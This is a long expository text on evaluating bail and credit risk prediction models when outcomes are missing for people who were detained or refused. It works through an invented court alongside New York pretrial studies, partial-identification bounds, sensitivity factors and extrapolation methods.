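This example is far too small to support a decision. With 100 cases per judge, the difference between 13% and 15% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. Each judge would have to hear about 2,400 cases for a difference of this size to reach twice its standard error. Few judges hear that many comparable cases, so it helps to pool judges into groups.

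The comparison also requires that cases be assigned to judges as if at random. If the strict judge sat on nights when police brought in more serious cases, the 15 failures would partly reflect the caseload, and the model would look better than it is. Contraction can evaluate the model only at release rates up to the lenient judge's 90%, so a court that wants to release 95% of defendants can't use it to assess the additional 5%.

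The 13 failures measure the model's performance alone only if the model would have detained the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained. A model that decided every case would rank all 100 defendants and might release some of those 10. Contraction keeps all 10 in jail, so the number of failures depends on the lenient judge's detentions as well as the model's.

### When every judge relies on the same cue

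In the two invented caseloads, each judge also hears 100 young defendants, 40 with family present and 60 without. Each judge releases the 40, of whom 2 fail, and detains the 60. The model was trained on decisions like these, so it gives every young defendant a score of 5%. In this example, it scores every older defendant higher than that.

| Invented caseload | Lenient judge | Lenient judge's cases after contraction | Strict judge |
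|---|---|---|---|
| Older defendants released | 90 (18 fail) | 80 (13 fail) | 80 (15 fail) |
| Young defendants released | 40 (2 fail) | 40 (2 fail) | 40 (2 fail) |
| All defendants released | 130 (20 fail) | 120 (15 fail) | 120 (17 fail) |

The 10 people with the highest scores are all older, so contraction removes the same 10 as before. The model has 15 failures to the strict judge's 17, and the analyst recommends it. The court then uses the model to choose which 120 of the next 200 defendants to release. It releases all 100 young defendants, because they have the lowest scores, and the 20 safest older ones. Of the young defendants, 32 fail, which is almost double the strict judge's total of 17 even without counting failures among the older ones.

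Every number in the contraction was correct, but it did not test the releases that went wrong, because neither judge had released a young defendant who came alone. The court could have expected the 15 failures the analyst calculated if it had used the model only to add detentions to a lenient judge's decisions.

Contraction depends on disagreement between judges, so the analyst should look for disagreement within each group that the model scores. In the invented court, the two judges release 90% and 80% of older defendants, but both release 40% of the young. Equal release rates in a group suggest that contraction provides little evidence about that group. Unequal rates would not remove the concern entirely, because the strict judge might detain some of the 40 young people whose families came while both judges still detained all 60 whose families did not.

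Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reaches a related conclusion from a formal model of decision-making, applied to the screening of job applicants. In his model, an algorithm can remove the biases in its training data only if the human decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise it preserves those biases or makes them worse. Inconsistent decisions work like small accidental experiments, because similar people get different decisions. Inconsistency among judges is therefore the main source of evidence for someone evaluating a prediction model trained on their decisions.

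*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* covers the opposite case, in which judges all agree, and treats their agreement as information. If experts consistently refuse a kind of case and there is reason to trust them, a developer can train the model to reflect what they seem to know. If nobody is sure whether the experts are right, an evaluator can still use their agreement to find where the model departs from them. In the invented court, young people who came alone would be first on a list of groups that the model would release and the judges almost never do, provided that someone had recorded who came alone.

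### Five groups of judges in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to New York City, which had enough cases to make chance a minor concern. They set aside 110,938 cases for testing and trained the model on the released defendants among the other 443,751.

Because New York did not assign cases to judges by lottery, the researchers compared judges who sat in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and year, and on the same day of the week. For example, defendants in a Brooklyn courthouse on one Monday in February 2009 were, on average, similar to those on another Monday that month. The data contained 1,628 such combinations, and the researchers kept the 577 in which at least five judges sat. These covered 56.5% of the sample, with an average of 909 cases and 12.9 judges each. Within them, the recorded features of defendants did not appear to vary with the judge's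 leniency. This supports the assumption that assignment was as good as random, although nobody can check whether unrecorded features were balanced too.

The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the other groups released 76.3%, 73.3%, 69.4% and 60.6%.

These differences helped explain why judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. The judges might have misjudged the risk, or understood it but thought detention too harsh for all but extreme cases. If they understood it, a stricter judge should begin by detaining the riskiest people whom a lenient judge would release. The second most lenient group of judges could have made all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% came from there. For the rest, these judges detained people with lower risk scores while releasing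 riskier defendants.

When the researchers divided defendants into 20 bands of predicted risk, no stricter group of judges released more people in any band than a more lenient group did. Stricter judges detained more people in almost every band, so the groups did not seem to disagree about who was dangerous.

Contraction then showed what the model could have done with the most lenient group's released defendants:

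| Compared with the most lenient group | Judges' extra detention | Judges' reduction in failures | Extra detention the model needed for the same reduction | Model's reduction with the judges' extra detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient group | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 2.8 points | 20.1% |
| Average of the four stricter groups | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 6.3 points | 32.9% |

The model's advantage was smaller against the strictest judges, but it still achieved the same reduction in failures with only about half of their extra detention. None of these figures depends on guessing what a detained person would have done.

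A court could put contraction into practice by having the model warn a judge who is about to release someone with a high predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated such warnings, assuming that judges always heed them, though real judges may not. When the warning was set at a predicted risk of 39.7%, detention rose by 2.9 percentage points and failures fell by 11.8%. At 30.7%, detention rose by 6.7 percentage points and failures fell by 23.4%.

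### The simulated release of detained defendants

Contraction can only evaluate detaining more people, but policymakers may also want to use a model to detain fewer. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore simulated a court that ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released them in order, starting with the lowest risk. When the simulation released someone the real judges had detained, they estimated that person's outcome from the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded features. They used a separate part of the data for these estimates so that chance patterns shared with the model would not make it appear more accurate.

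Under the real judges, 11.3% of all defendants were released and then missed court. At the same release rate, the model reduced missed court dates by 24.7%, which would bring the 11.3% down to about 8.5%. Alternatively, the court could use the model to cut the detention rate from 26.4% to 15.4%, a fall of roughly 42%, with no increase in missed court dates. The model also did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads.

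The exact percentages depend on the version of the study. The February 2017 working paper gives 24.8% and 42.0% in its abstract, but 24.7% and 41.8% in its introduction. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* gives 24.7% and 41.9%, which are the figures to cite. The differences don't affect any conclusion. The results for the five groups of judges and the checks described below come from the working paper.

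The researchers repeated the simulation with 151,461 felony defendants arrested in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, this time counting either a missed court date or a rearrest as a failure. The gains were smaller but still large, with 18.8% fewer failures at the same release rate, or 24.5% less detention with the same number of failures. The researchers also considered whether New York's judges might have accepted more missed court dates to prevent other crimes. In the New York simulation, ranking defendants only by their risk of missing court also reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for violent crime by 15%.

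### Checks for unrecorded information

These simulated releases would repeat the invented court's mistake if detained New Yorkers were riskier than their recorded features suggested. Kleinberg and colleagues used several checks to look for signs of this. Applying each check to the invented court as well shows which errors that check can detect.

The most lenient judges might have been unusually good at reading people, in which case the contraction results would partly reflect a skill that a model could not reproduce elsewhere. Suppose that in the invented court only the lenient judge noticed families, while the strict judge released young defendants at random. A model trained on the lenient judge's cases would predict a 5% failure rate for young defendants, but 32% of the young defendants the strict judge released would fail. To check for such a gap, the researchers trained a model on defendants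 released by the most lenient group of judges and compared its predictions with outcomes in the other four groups. Predicted and actual failure rates were close in all four, across the whole range of risk.

This is good evidence that the lenient judges had no special skill, but equally skilled judges would also pass the check. In the invented court as first described, both judges release only young people with family present, and 5% of those released fail in each caseload, so the predictions would match the outcomes perfectly.

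The researchers also compared each judge with himself or herself. A judge's release rate varied between courthouses, months and days of the week, and they estimated the following relationship:

Y = γ₀ + γ₁ × predicted risk + γ₂ × (judge's release rate in these cases − judge's overall release rate)

They reasoned that if judges used unrecorded information well, defendants would do better than predicted in the places and periods where a judge released more people, and γ₂ would be negative. The estimate was precise and indistinguishable from zero, at 0.012 with a standard error of 0.012. When a judge's release rate was 10 percentage points above that judge's own average, the failure rate was about 0.1 points higher than predicted, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4 points.

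The expected sign of γ₂ depends on why a judge's release rate changes. It would be negative if a judge released more people in a month when defendants happened to look safer in ways that the data omit, and positive if the judge became more willing to take chances and released people who looked worse. Suppose one of the invented judges sometimes releases 12 of the 60 young people who come alone, and 6 of those 12 fail. The release rate among the young rises from 40% to 52%, and the failure rate among those released rises from 5% to 15.4%, so γ₂ for these defendants would be about 0.87. New York's estimate rules out an average effect close to that size, although smaller effects in opposite directions could cancel out. The check would miss judges who, like the invented judges before this change, never relax their use of the cue.

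The model of the judges' own decisions, which beat the real judges in New York, is a stronger test. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that a formula fitted to an expert's past decisions can outperform the expert, because it applies the expert's usual policy without lapses.

In the invented court, the same comparison would suggest that the judges use information missing from the records. The two judges together release 250 of their 400 defendants, and 37 fail. A rule that imitated their decisions using only the recorded features would release all 200 older defendants first, because the judges release them more often, and then 50 young ones without regard to family. An analyst who filled in missing outcomes from released defendants would count about 41 failures, but the true number would be about 56. Either way, the rule does worse than the judges. New York showed the opposite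 pattern, so the city as a whole was not like the invented court.

Finally, the researchers calculated a worst case. For each level of predicted risk, they assumed that a share of defendants equal to the release rate of the most lenient group of judges would fail as often as the model predicted, and that the rest would certainly fail if released. They also tried milder assumptions, in which these remaining defendants were riskier by a fixed factor. Even in the worst case, the model kept 58.3% of its reduction in failures and 44.2% of its reduction in detention. Applied to the main results, those shares leave a fall of about 14% in failures or about 19% in detention.

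In the invented court, the lenient judge releases 40% of young defendants. Under this calculation, the analyst would assume that 5% of those released and all of the other 60% would fail, giving an average failure rate of 62%. That is far above the true 32%, and it would no longer support releasing young defendants.

New York's results held up because most of the gain came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes were therefore known. The researchers broke the simulated ranking into exchanges in which the model detained one person and released another. Some exchanges were worthwhile even though the person released had an above-average risk, because the person detained had a much higher one. The evidence is therefore strongest for detaining more of the riskiest defendants, which many of the model's supporters may find its least attractive use. The projected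 42% reduction in detention depends more heavily on people whose behaviour nobody observed, and in the worst case it shrinks by more than half.

Together, the checks make it hard to believe that New York's judges had enough useful unrecorded information to overturn the overall result. But the model could still release the wrong people in one group while the citywide total remained favourable, and a supervisor who relied on the citywide figures could not identify that group.

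### Testing judges for systematic mistakes

Researchers can also test for mistakes by judges without deciding how much the judges' unrecorded information was worth. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies a method that Rambachan developed in 2022 to the same city and years. Ludwig also worked on the original study, so the two studies are not fully independent, but the newer one makes assumptions much more favorable to judges.

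The comparison starts with a hypothetical judge who predicts risk accurately from the recorded features and anything else visible in the courtroom, releases people whose risk is below some threshold, and detains the rest. The threshold may vary with a few recorded features, such as age, because a judge may reasonably prefer to be lenient with the young. Among people of the same age, the average failure rate of those released cannot exceed the threshold, and the average rate at which those detained would have failed if released cannot be below it. This holds in every category of predicted risk, whatever the judge noticed in court. If the people a judge released in one category fail more often than people of the same age detained in another possibly could have, no unrecorded information can explain the decisions.

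No one can observe whether detained people would have failed if released, but lenient judges' decisions help set an upper limit on how many would have. Suppose, with invented figures, that lenient judges release 90% of a low-risk category, and that 5% of the whole category are released and fail. Even if all of the detained 10% would have failed, at most 15% of the category could fail. Another judge detains 30% of a comparable category, and 3% of that whole category are released and fail. At most another 12% of the category could then be people who were detained and would have failed, which is 40% of those this judge detained. If 45% of the high-risk people whom the same judge released fail, the judge has ranked the two categories wrongly.

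Rambachan and Ludwig tested the 25 judges with the most cases in their sample, who had each heard at least 5,000 cases and 243,118 in total. They predicted risk using data on defendants released by other judges, so that the model wasn't fitted to the decisions being tested, and divided the predictions into ten categories. They then repeated the test with different assumptions about which features a judge might legitimately care about: none, race only, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony.

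At least five of the 25 judges (20%) made systematic mistakes. These judges underreacted to risk, meaning they distinguished too little between defendants whose records suggested low risk and those whose records suggested high risk. This fits the earlier finding that stricter judges detained people from across the whole range of risk. In a further simulation, replacing these judges with a statistical rule did at least as well as keeping them, under a range of views about how to weigh missed court dates against detention.

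The percentage is a minimum. The other judges did not necessarily predict well, because a judge can pass when the data are uninformative. When lenient judges release few people in a category, the highest possible failure rate among the detained approaches 100%, and almost any decision becomes defensible.

The main weakness of the test is its assumption that unrecorded information affects only a judge's prediction, not the judge's view of how much harm detention would do. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that family circumstances could violate this assumption. For example, a mother who looks after small children alone may be more likely to miss court because she has nobody to mind them, and jailing her would do more damage. A judge who releases her despite the higher risk has not made a prediction error, but the test could count the release as one. They therefore describe their result as a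 joint test of the judges' predictions and of the assumption about how judges view harm. They also note that New York substantially changed its bail rules in 2019, so neither study describes how judges there decide today.

Kleinberg and colleagues infer that the unrecorded information was mostly noise. Rambachan and Ludwig don't need that inference, and their finding doesn't establish it, because a judge can misread a criminal record and still learn something useful from what he sees in the courtroom. The invented strict judge barely beats chance with older defendants and might fail the test on those cases alone, yet he is right to release the young defendants whose families came and detain those whose families didn't. Replacing him with the model would correct his mistakes about older defendants but lose what he learns about young ones from seeing whether their families came.

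## Bounding the risk of people who were never released

The invented court's records contain no outcomes for the 600 young defendants who came alone, but an analyst can still calculate the range of possible failure rates for all 1,000. The range is widest when the analyst assumes nothing about the 600, and each assumption narrows it. Economists call this approach partial identification, and the econometrician Charles Manski did much of the early work on it around 1990.

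### What the records imply without assumptions

The judges released 400 young defendants, of whom 20 failed. If none of the other 600 would have failed, the average for all 1,000 is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If all 600 would have failed, it is 620 in 1,000, or 62%. These limits are the no-assumption bounds:

P(Y = 1 and released | X) ≤ P(Y = 1 | X) ≤ P(Y = 1 and released | X) + P(detained | X)

The width of the range equals the share of the group that judges detained, here 60 points. More cases from the same judges would not narrow it. The lenient judge released 90 in 100 older defendants, and 18 of those released failed, so the range for the older group is only 18% to 28%. The two groups' ranges overlap, so the records cannot establish which group is riskier, even though a model trained on released defendants scores the older group as four times as risky.

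For the young, the midpoint of the bounds is 32%, which equals the true risk only because exactly half of the detained defendants in this example would fail if released. The midpoint is therefore not a reliable best guess in general.

A column for family presence would show which defendants have no outcomes, but it would not narrow the range for the average.

Even with bounds this wide, an analyst can sometimes prove that one algorithm is better than another. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a way to do this without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. The method applies to algorithms that make yes-or-no predictions for two groups of people. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong predictions in each group, and unfairness by how far the groups differ in the share who receive each decision. The analyst fills in every missing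 outcome with the current algorithm's prediction, so that algorithm counts as correct about everyone whose outcome is unknown. This is the worst case for any alternative algorithm. If an alternative still makes fewer errors in both groups and is no more unfair, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

In an invented example, the current algorithm predicts failure for 100 people with the same recorded features. Judges released 80 of them, and 20 of those failed. Even if the 20 who were not released would all have failed, the current algorithm is wrong about 60 people, while a challenger that predicted success for all 100 would be wrong about 40. If judges had instead released only 40 people, of whom 10 failed, the same assumption about those not released would give 30 errors for the current algorithm and 70 for the challenger, so the analyst could not prove that the challenger makes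 fewer errors.

The paper also shows how to construct the challenger with the largest guaranteed improvement for both groups. It has no empirical application yet, so nobody knows how often real records would allow such a proof. The proof requires that every category of case include some released people who failed and some who did not. The invented court meets this condition only if nobody records family presence, because recording it would make young defendants who come alone a separate category, and judges released none of them.

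### Adding judges who release more people

Suppose a second group of judges in the invented court hears comparable cases but sometimes releases young people who come alone. Out of every 1,000 young defendants, these judges release 520, of whom 80 fail. If all 1,000 had been released, the failure rate would have been between 8%, if none of the other 480 had failed, and 56%, if all of them had. If the assignment of cases to judges is as good as random, the true rate must lie within both this range and the first group's, which places it between 8% and 56%.

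That range is still wide, but it excludes the 5% that the model predicts for young defendants. Cases from judges who release a few more people can therefore show that the model's prediction is wrong, but not what the correct number is.

In this example the stricter judges don't narrow the range, because their range contains the other one. A third group of judges might release 600 in 1,000 and see 60 failures, which gives a range of 6% to 46%. The combined range would then be 8% to 46%, with the lower bound from the second group and the upper bound from the third. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) includes this calculation in a general method for bounding both people's risks and a model's accuracy. If one group's lower bound is above another group's upper bound, either the caseloads were not comparable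 or chance has distorted the figures. Chance matters most when judges have few cases, since one caseload that happens to have many failures can raise the lower bound for the whole court.

Rambachan and colleagues also derive a rule for making decisions when only a range is available, which is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose the court considers releasing someone who fails four times as bad as detaining someone who would not have failed. If the court knew the risk exactly, it would release people whose risk was 20% or less. With a range, it compares 20% with a weighted average of the two ends, giving the upper end a weight of 0.8 and the lower end 0.2. For young defendants the average is 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 8%, or 46.4%, which is above 20%, so the court would detain them all. That includes the 400 whose families came and whom the judges rightly release.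 A cautious rule like this may do more harm than the judges it replaces, because it cannot distinguish these 400 from the other young defendants.

### The sensitivity factor

The no-assumption bounds allow for the possibility that every detained person would have failed, which few people would believe of a real court. An analyst can limit how different the detained are by choosing a sensitivity factor, α. This is the number of times riskier that detained people are assumed to be than released people with the same recorded features. Kleinberg and colleagues used fixed factors of this kind in the milder versions of their worst-case check. For the original judges in the invented court, the average is

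0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × α × 5% = 2% + 3% × α

until α reaches 20, when the detained group's risk is 100%.

| α | Failure rate of detained young defendants | Average for all young defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% |
| 6 | 30% | 20% |
| 10 (the truth in this court) | 50% | 32% |
| 20 | 100% | 62% |

If the court will release all young defendants as long as their average risk is at most 20%, its decision changes at α = 6. An analyst can report this tipping point without claiming to know α. The 400 defendants with family already go free, so the new policy affects only the other 600, and the court should consider whether to apply its limit to them alone. If it does, the tipping point is α = 4.

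### Arguing for a plausible factor

The original judges' records cannot show which row of the table is right, but cases from the second group of judges provide some evidence. They put the average between 8% and 56%, so α for the original judges is between 2 and 18. Applying a model trained on released defendants to everyone assumes that α = 1, which this range rules out.

People who work in the court can help if the analyst asks about failure rates instead of α. Defence lawyers may have no opinion on whether α exceeds 6, but they may well have one on whether 30% of young people who come alone would miss court or be rearrested if released, compared with 5% of the others. Their answers would still be opinions, and lawyers mostly can't observe what people who were never released would have done.

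The analyst can also hide a recorded feature that judges use, such as earlier missed court dates, and calculate how much riskier detained people appear than released people who match them on the remaining features. If the result is 1.5, anyone who proposes an α of 6 should explain why the unrecorded information would matter so much more than a history of missed dates. This comparison is only a guide, and it could badly mislead the analyst in the invented court, where the unrecorded cue really is that strong.

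In lending and medicine, analysts may have a substitute outcome for everyone. Rambachan and colleagues give the examples of default on a different loan and a patient's later health. The substitute has to be as informative about the people decision-makers refused as about those they accepted. Few such substitutes exist for bail, because jail prevents most of the conduct they would have to measure.

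A factor that suits one group or court may not suit another. In New York, 56.3% of released defendants in the riskiest 1% missed court, so α in that group cannot exceed about 1.8, since no failure rate can exceed 100%. α also depends on the judges. For the second group of judges in the invented court, 15.4% of released young defendants fail and 50% of the detained would, so α is 3.25 instead of 10, although the defendants are the same. For these judges, the average reaches the 20% limit at an α of about 1.6. A court that took α = 3.25 from them and applied it to the original judges' records would estimate an average of about 12% and wrongly release everyone.

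### Bail policies with an unknown hidden factor

The analyst can also treat the strength of the unrecorded information as unknown and use a statistical model to produce a range of estimates. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* does this for 165,055 nonviolent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office charged between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69% of these defendants without payment and set bail for the rest. Of those released without payment, 15% missed court, compared with 9% of those who had bail set. The data include an outcome for every defendant, but only under the decision the judge made.

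The researchers gave each case a hypothetical number that stood for whatever the judge knew that the data omit. In their model, a higher number made the judge more likely to set bail and the defendant more likely to miss court, whether or not bail was set. They gave the strength of these effects broad prior distributions, which describe how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the data, and then calculated which combinations of values fitted the records. This produced a range of likely failure rates for each policy of releasing everyone below some level of predicted risk.

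The bands were wider for policies whose release rates were further from the judges' current rate. The ordinary estimate, which ignores unrecorded information, fell below the bands for policies that released almost everyone. Even so, some policies would have released more people without payment than the judges did, with fewer missed court dates.

To test the method, the researchers created artificial cases in which they knew the outcome under both decisions, then hid most of the recorded features. The bands contained the true failure rates whether the method used only age, age and gender, or age, gender and earlier missed court dates. An older method often missed the true rates. It assumed that the hidden factor could at most double the odds of bail and of missing court, or triple them in a second version. In the invented court, coming without family multiplies the odds of failure by 19, which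 is well above both limits.

This success is encouraging, but the hidden features were all ones that someone had thought to record. The researchers acknowledge that they build assumptions into the form of the model and the prior distributions. If judges never release anyone with a particular cue, the data cannot correct those assumptions for that group.

The study also gives a reason for optimism that released defendants' outcomes can still rank groups correctly by risk. Suppose risk, measured on a log-odds scale, has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every recorded group, and judges release everyone below one fixed level of true risk. Released people will then be safer on average than their group as a whole, but those from a riskier group will still be riskier on average than those from a safer one. In the artificial cases, policies based on the released defendants' outcomes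 performed almost as well as policies based on everyone's.

The order of the groups can reverse when the spread of risk within them differs greatly. In the study's hypothetical example, young defendants have an observed failure rate of 5% and a true rate of 17%, while older defendants have a rate of 10%. The ranking in the invented court reversed for the same reason. A court that detains a fixed number of people by rank has some protection against errors in the scores, but that protection is weakest where a recorded group mixes very safe and very risky people.

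### How credit scores change with α

Rambachan and colleagues applied the sensitivity factor to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. For the rest, the bank could have refused the loan or the applicant could have turned down the terms, perhaps after a better offer elsewhere. Such an offer could be related to the applicant's risk, but the data would not record it.

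The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded applicants with the same features, and at most α times as risky. They built one score from funded loans alone and another that used the upper bound on risk with α = 2. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching between the two scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. Allowing for hidden risk can therefore change who gets a loan as well as the average risk the bank expects.

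They then evaluated an ordinary score trained on funded loans:

| Measure | α = 1 | Range with a larger α |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (α up to 2) |
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (α up to 1.5) |

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise). At α = 1 it was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others, which would suggest that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants. The ranges for the two groups began to overlap at α = 1.69, so the difference could be an illusion only if unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The AUC was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group.

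The score's mean squared error is oddly high. Predicting 2% for every funded applicant would give an error of about 0.02, so the score appears to overstate many people's risk. The results are better evidence of how α affects an evaluation than of how well a bank's working model performs.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released everyone, the average risk could be measured directly. Courts rarely have such a judge, but an analyst can look at how failures change from strict judges to lenient ones and extend the pattern to a release rate of 100%. This produces a single number instead of a range, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the pattern.

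The invented court shows how much depends on that assumption. Its original judges release 40% of young defendants and see 2 failures per 100 cases heard, while the second group of judges releases 52% and sees 8. Per 100 cases, 12 more releases bring 6 more failures, so a straight line adds half a failure for each further release and reaches 32 failures when everyone is released. But an analyst could equally well draw the line through the failure rates among released defendants, which are 5% and 15.4%, and that line reaches about 57% when everyone is released.

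| Release rate | Failures per 100 cases | Failure rate among the released | Straight line through the first two failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 52% | 8 | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 70% | 17 | 24.3% | 31.0% |
| 100% | 32 | 32% | 56.9% |

The first line is right because once the invented judges have released everyone whose family came, each further release is a young person who came alone, and half of these people fail. The failure rate among the released rises quickly at first, when a few risky people join a safe group, and then levels off. The second line wrongly continues the early rise.

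The second line would instead be right in a court where risk increased steadily from the first defendant judges would release to the last. Even in the invented court, the first line works only above a release rate of 40%. If extended below 36%, it would predict a negative number of failures.

The two observed points are not enough to determine which pattern applies. If the remaining 480 young defendants failed at 25%, the average would be 20%, and if they failed at 75%, it would be 44%. The records of both groups of judges would be the same in either case. The bounds exclude 57% by only about a point, and the curve could end anywhere between 8% and 56%. The bounds would be much narrower if the most lenient judges released 90% or 95% of defendants, so a court should check how close its most lenient judges come to releasing everyone before it relies on an extrapolation.

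### Misconduct risk by race in New York

Some judges in New York came much closer to releasing every defendant. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. They tested whether judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same risk of missing a court date or being rearrested. After adjustment for the court and time of the hearing, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants. Part of that gap could reflect a difference in risk, which the researchers could not measure directly because judges had detained 27% of defendants.

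The average risk of each group matters because it determines how many of the defendants judges saw would fail if released and how many would not. In the invented court, judges released 20 young defendants who failed and 380 who did not. If the average risk of young defendants is 32%, judges released 6% of those who would fail and 56% of those who would not. If the analyst wrongly used 57%, the share of safe defendants released would appear to be 88%, and the judges would seem far better at recognising safe defendants than they are.

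Arnold and colleagues plotted the failure rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, separately by race, and extrapolated to a release rate of 100%. They tried a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a local linear fit, which gives the most weight to judges whose release rates are closest to 100%.

| Method | Estimated white risk | Estimated Black risk | Part of the 6.8-point gap due to discrimination |
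|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The methods' estimates of Black defendants' risk differ by up to 4.2 points, but by every method's estimate, discrimination accounts for most of the gap. With white risk held at 34.6%, Black risk would have to be about 17 points higher for the estimated discrimination to disappear. Bounds that allow for anything from none to all of the detained defendants failing also imply substantial discrimination, even when they are based on a release rate of only 80%. These bounds make the finding much more persuasive than the extrapolation alone would.

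The straight line can be right even if judges disagree about who was safest and some predict better than others, as long as lenient judges are on average as good at predicting as strict ones. If skill changes steadily with leniency, the quadratic curve can be right.

The researchers checked their method on the risk predicted from recorded features, which they could calculate for everyone. They extrapolated the average prediction among released defendants and compared the result with the average for all defendants. The local linear estimate was close for both races, although its 95% interval narrowly missed the true average for white defendants. This is useful evidence about selection on recorded features, but the method would also pass this check in the invented court. All the young defendants there have the same recorded features and hence the same prediction, so the extrapolated line would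 be flat and exactly right, even though the real failure rate climbed from 5% to 32%.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the same approach to a model's recommendations. They trained the model on released defendants without using race, ethnicity or gender, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the share that judges had released. They then used extrapolation to estimate how many people the model would release who would go on to fail, including people whom judges had detained. Their figures imply that, of the defendants who would fail if released, the model would release about 65% of those who were white and 49% of those who were Black.

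Among people with the same potential for misconduct, the model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Analyzing only released defendants would have given a disparity 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Arnold and colleagues conclude that selective labels caused little bias in this measurement. That conclusion depends on the extrapolation being correct and applies only to averages for two large groups.

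## Training when outcomes are missing for the people refused

To build a model for everyone who comes before the invented court, a developer has to account for the 600 young defendants without outcomes. Leaving them out of the training data produces the 5% prediction. Developers often try to correct for the gap by giving some released defendants more weight or by filling in outcomes for the detained. Both methods also produce 5%, because they use only information from the same 400 released people. An effective correction needs information from another source, and each possible source has drawbacks.

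### Reweighting and filling in outcomes

Reweighting restores each recorded group's share of the data, but it cannot correct for differences between released and detained people within a group, and it can make the estimate worse. The lenient judge in the invented court released 90 of 100 older defendants and 40 of 100 young ones, and 20 of these 130 people failed, a rate of 15.4%. Reweighting lowers the estimate for all 200 defendants to 12.5%, further from the true rate of 26%. This happens because reweighting gives the most extra weight to the released young defendants, who were less typical of their group than the released older defendants were of theirs.

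Filling in outcomes for the 600 people refused bail from released people with the same recorded features adds 30 imputed failures to the 20 observed ones, so the failure rate stays at 5% (50 in 1,000). Software that treats all 1,000 outcomes as observed would narrow the 95% interval from about 3–7% to about 3.6–6.4%. This overstates the precision of the estimate, because the imputed outcomes add no new observations.

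Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turned down, and credit analysts call estimating those applicants' outcomes "reject inference". An analyst may use the default rate of accepted applicants with similar scores, or raise it by some factor because they believe refused applicants are riskier. Choosing that factor amounts to choosing a value of α. Researchers have doubted the practice since at least 2004, when Crook and Banasik asked in the title of an article whether reject inference really improves scoring models.

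Copying is reasonable if the lender decided only on what is in the file. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a current version of this method, which keeps the real outcome of each accepted person and draws a random outcome for each rejected person, using a model's predicted probability. The method is sound in that paper's setting because the decision-maker sees only the recorded features. It would not be sound if a loan officer also met the applicants.

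A doubly robust estimate combines the two corrections, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses one to evaluate models. The analyst predicts everyone's outcome, then adjusts the average prediction by the weighted errors among people whose outcomes are available. The estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right, which helps when the recorded features explain who was selected. In the invented court, the 20 released young defendants who failed each exceed the predicted 0.05 by 0.95, and the 380 who did not fail each fall short of it by 0.05. The errors total 19 in each direction, so they cancel and the estimate stays at 5%.

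*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* tests reweighting on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known outcomes. The researchers simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the applications these officers refused. The officers' decisions depended partly on what the recorded features could not predict about the outcome. The paper reports that reweighted models were about as accurate as models with no correction.

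### Recording the missing feature

Once someone has identified the missing information, a clerk can start to record it, but this helps only with future cases because nobody can reconstruct who sat in the courtroom three years ago. In the original invented court, recording it also provides no outcomes for young people who come alone, because judges still detain them all.

The family-presence column becomes much more useful if judges release even a few of the defendants without family present. In the version of the court where judges release 120 of these 600 defendants more or less at random, 60 of the 120 fail. Each of the 120 can stand for five people, so their 60 failures count as 300. Adding the 20 failures among defendants with family gives 320 in 1,000, or 32%. Reweighting now works because the data include the feature that judges used. The model can also score defendants with family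 at 5% and those without at 50%, which no other repair can do without this column.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that developers can make a model worse by recording and adding an extra feature if the model's outcome measure is biased. A court may care about new crimes, for example, but can count only new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do.

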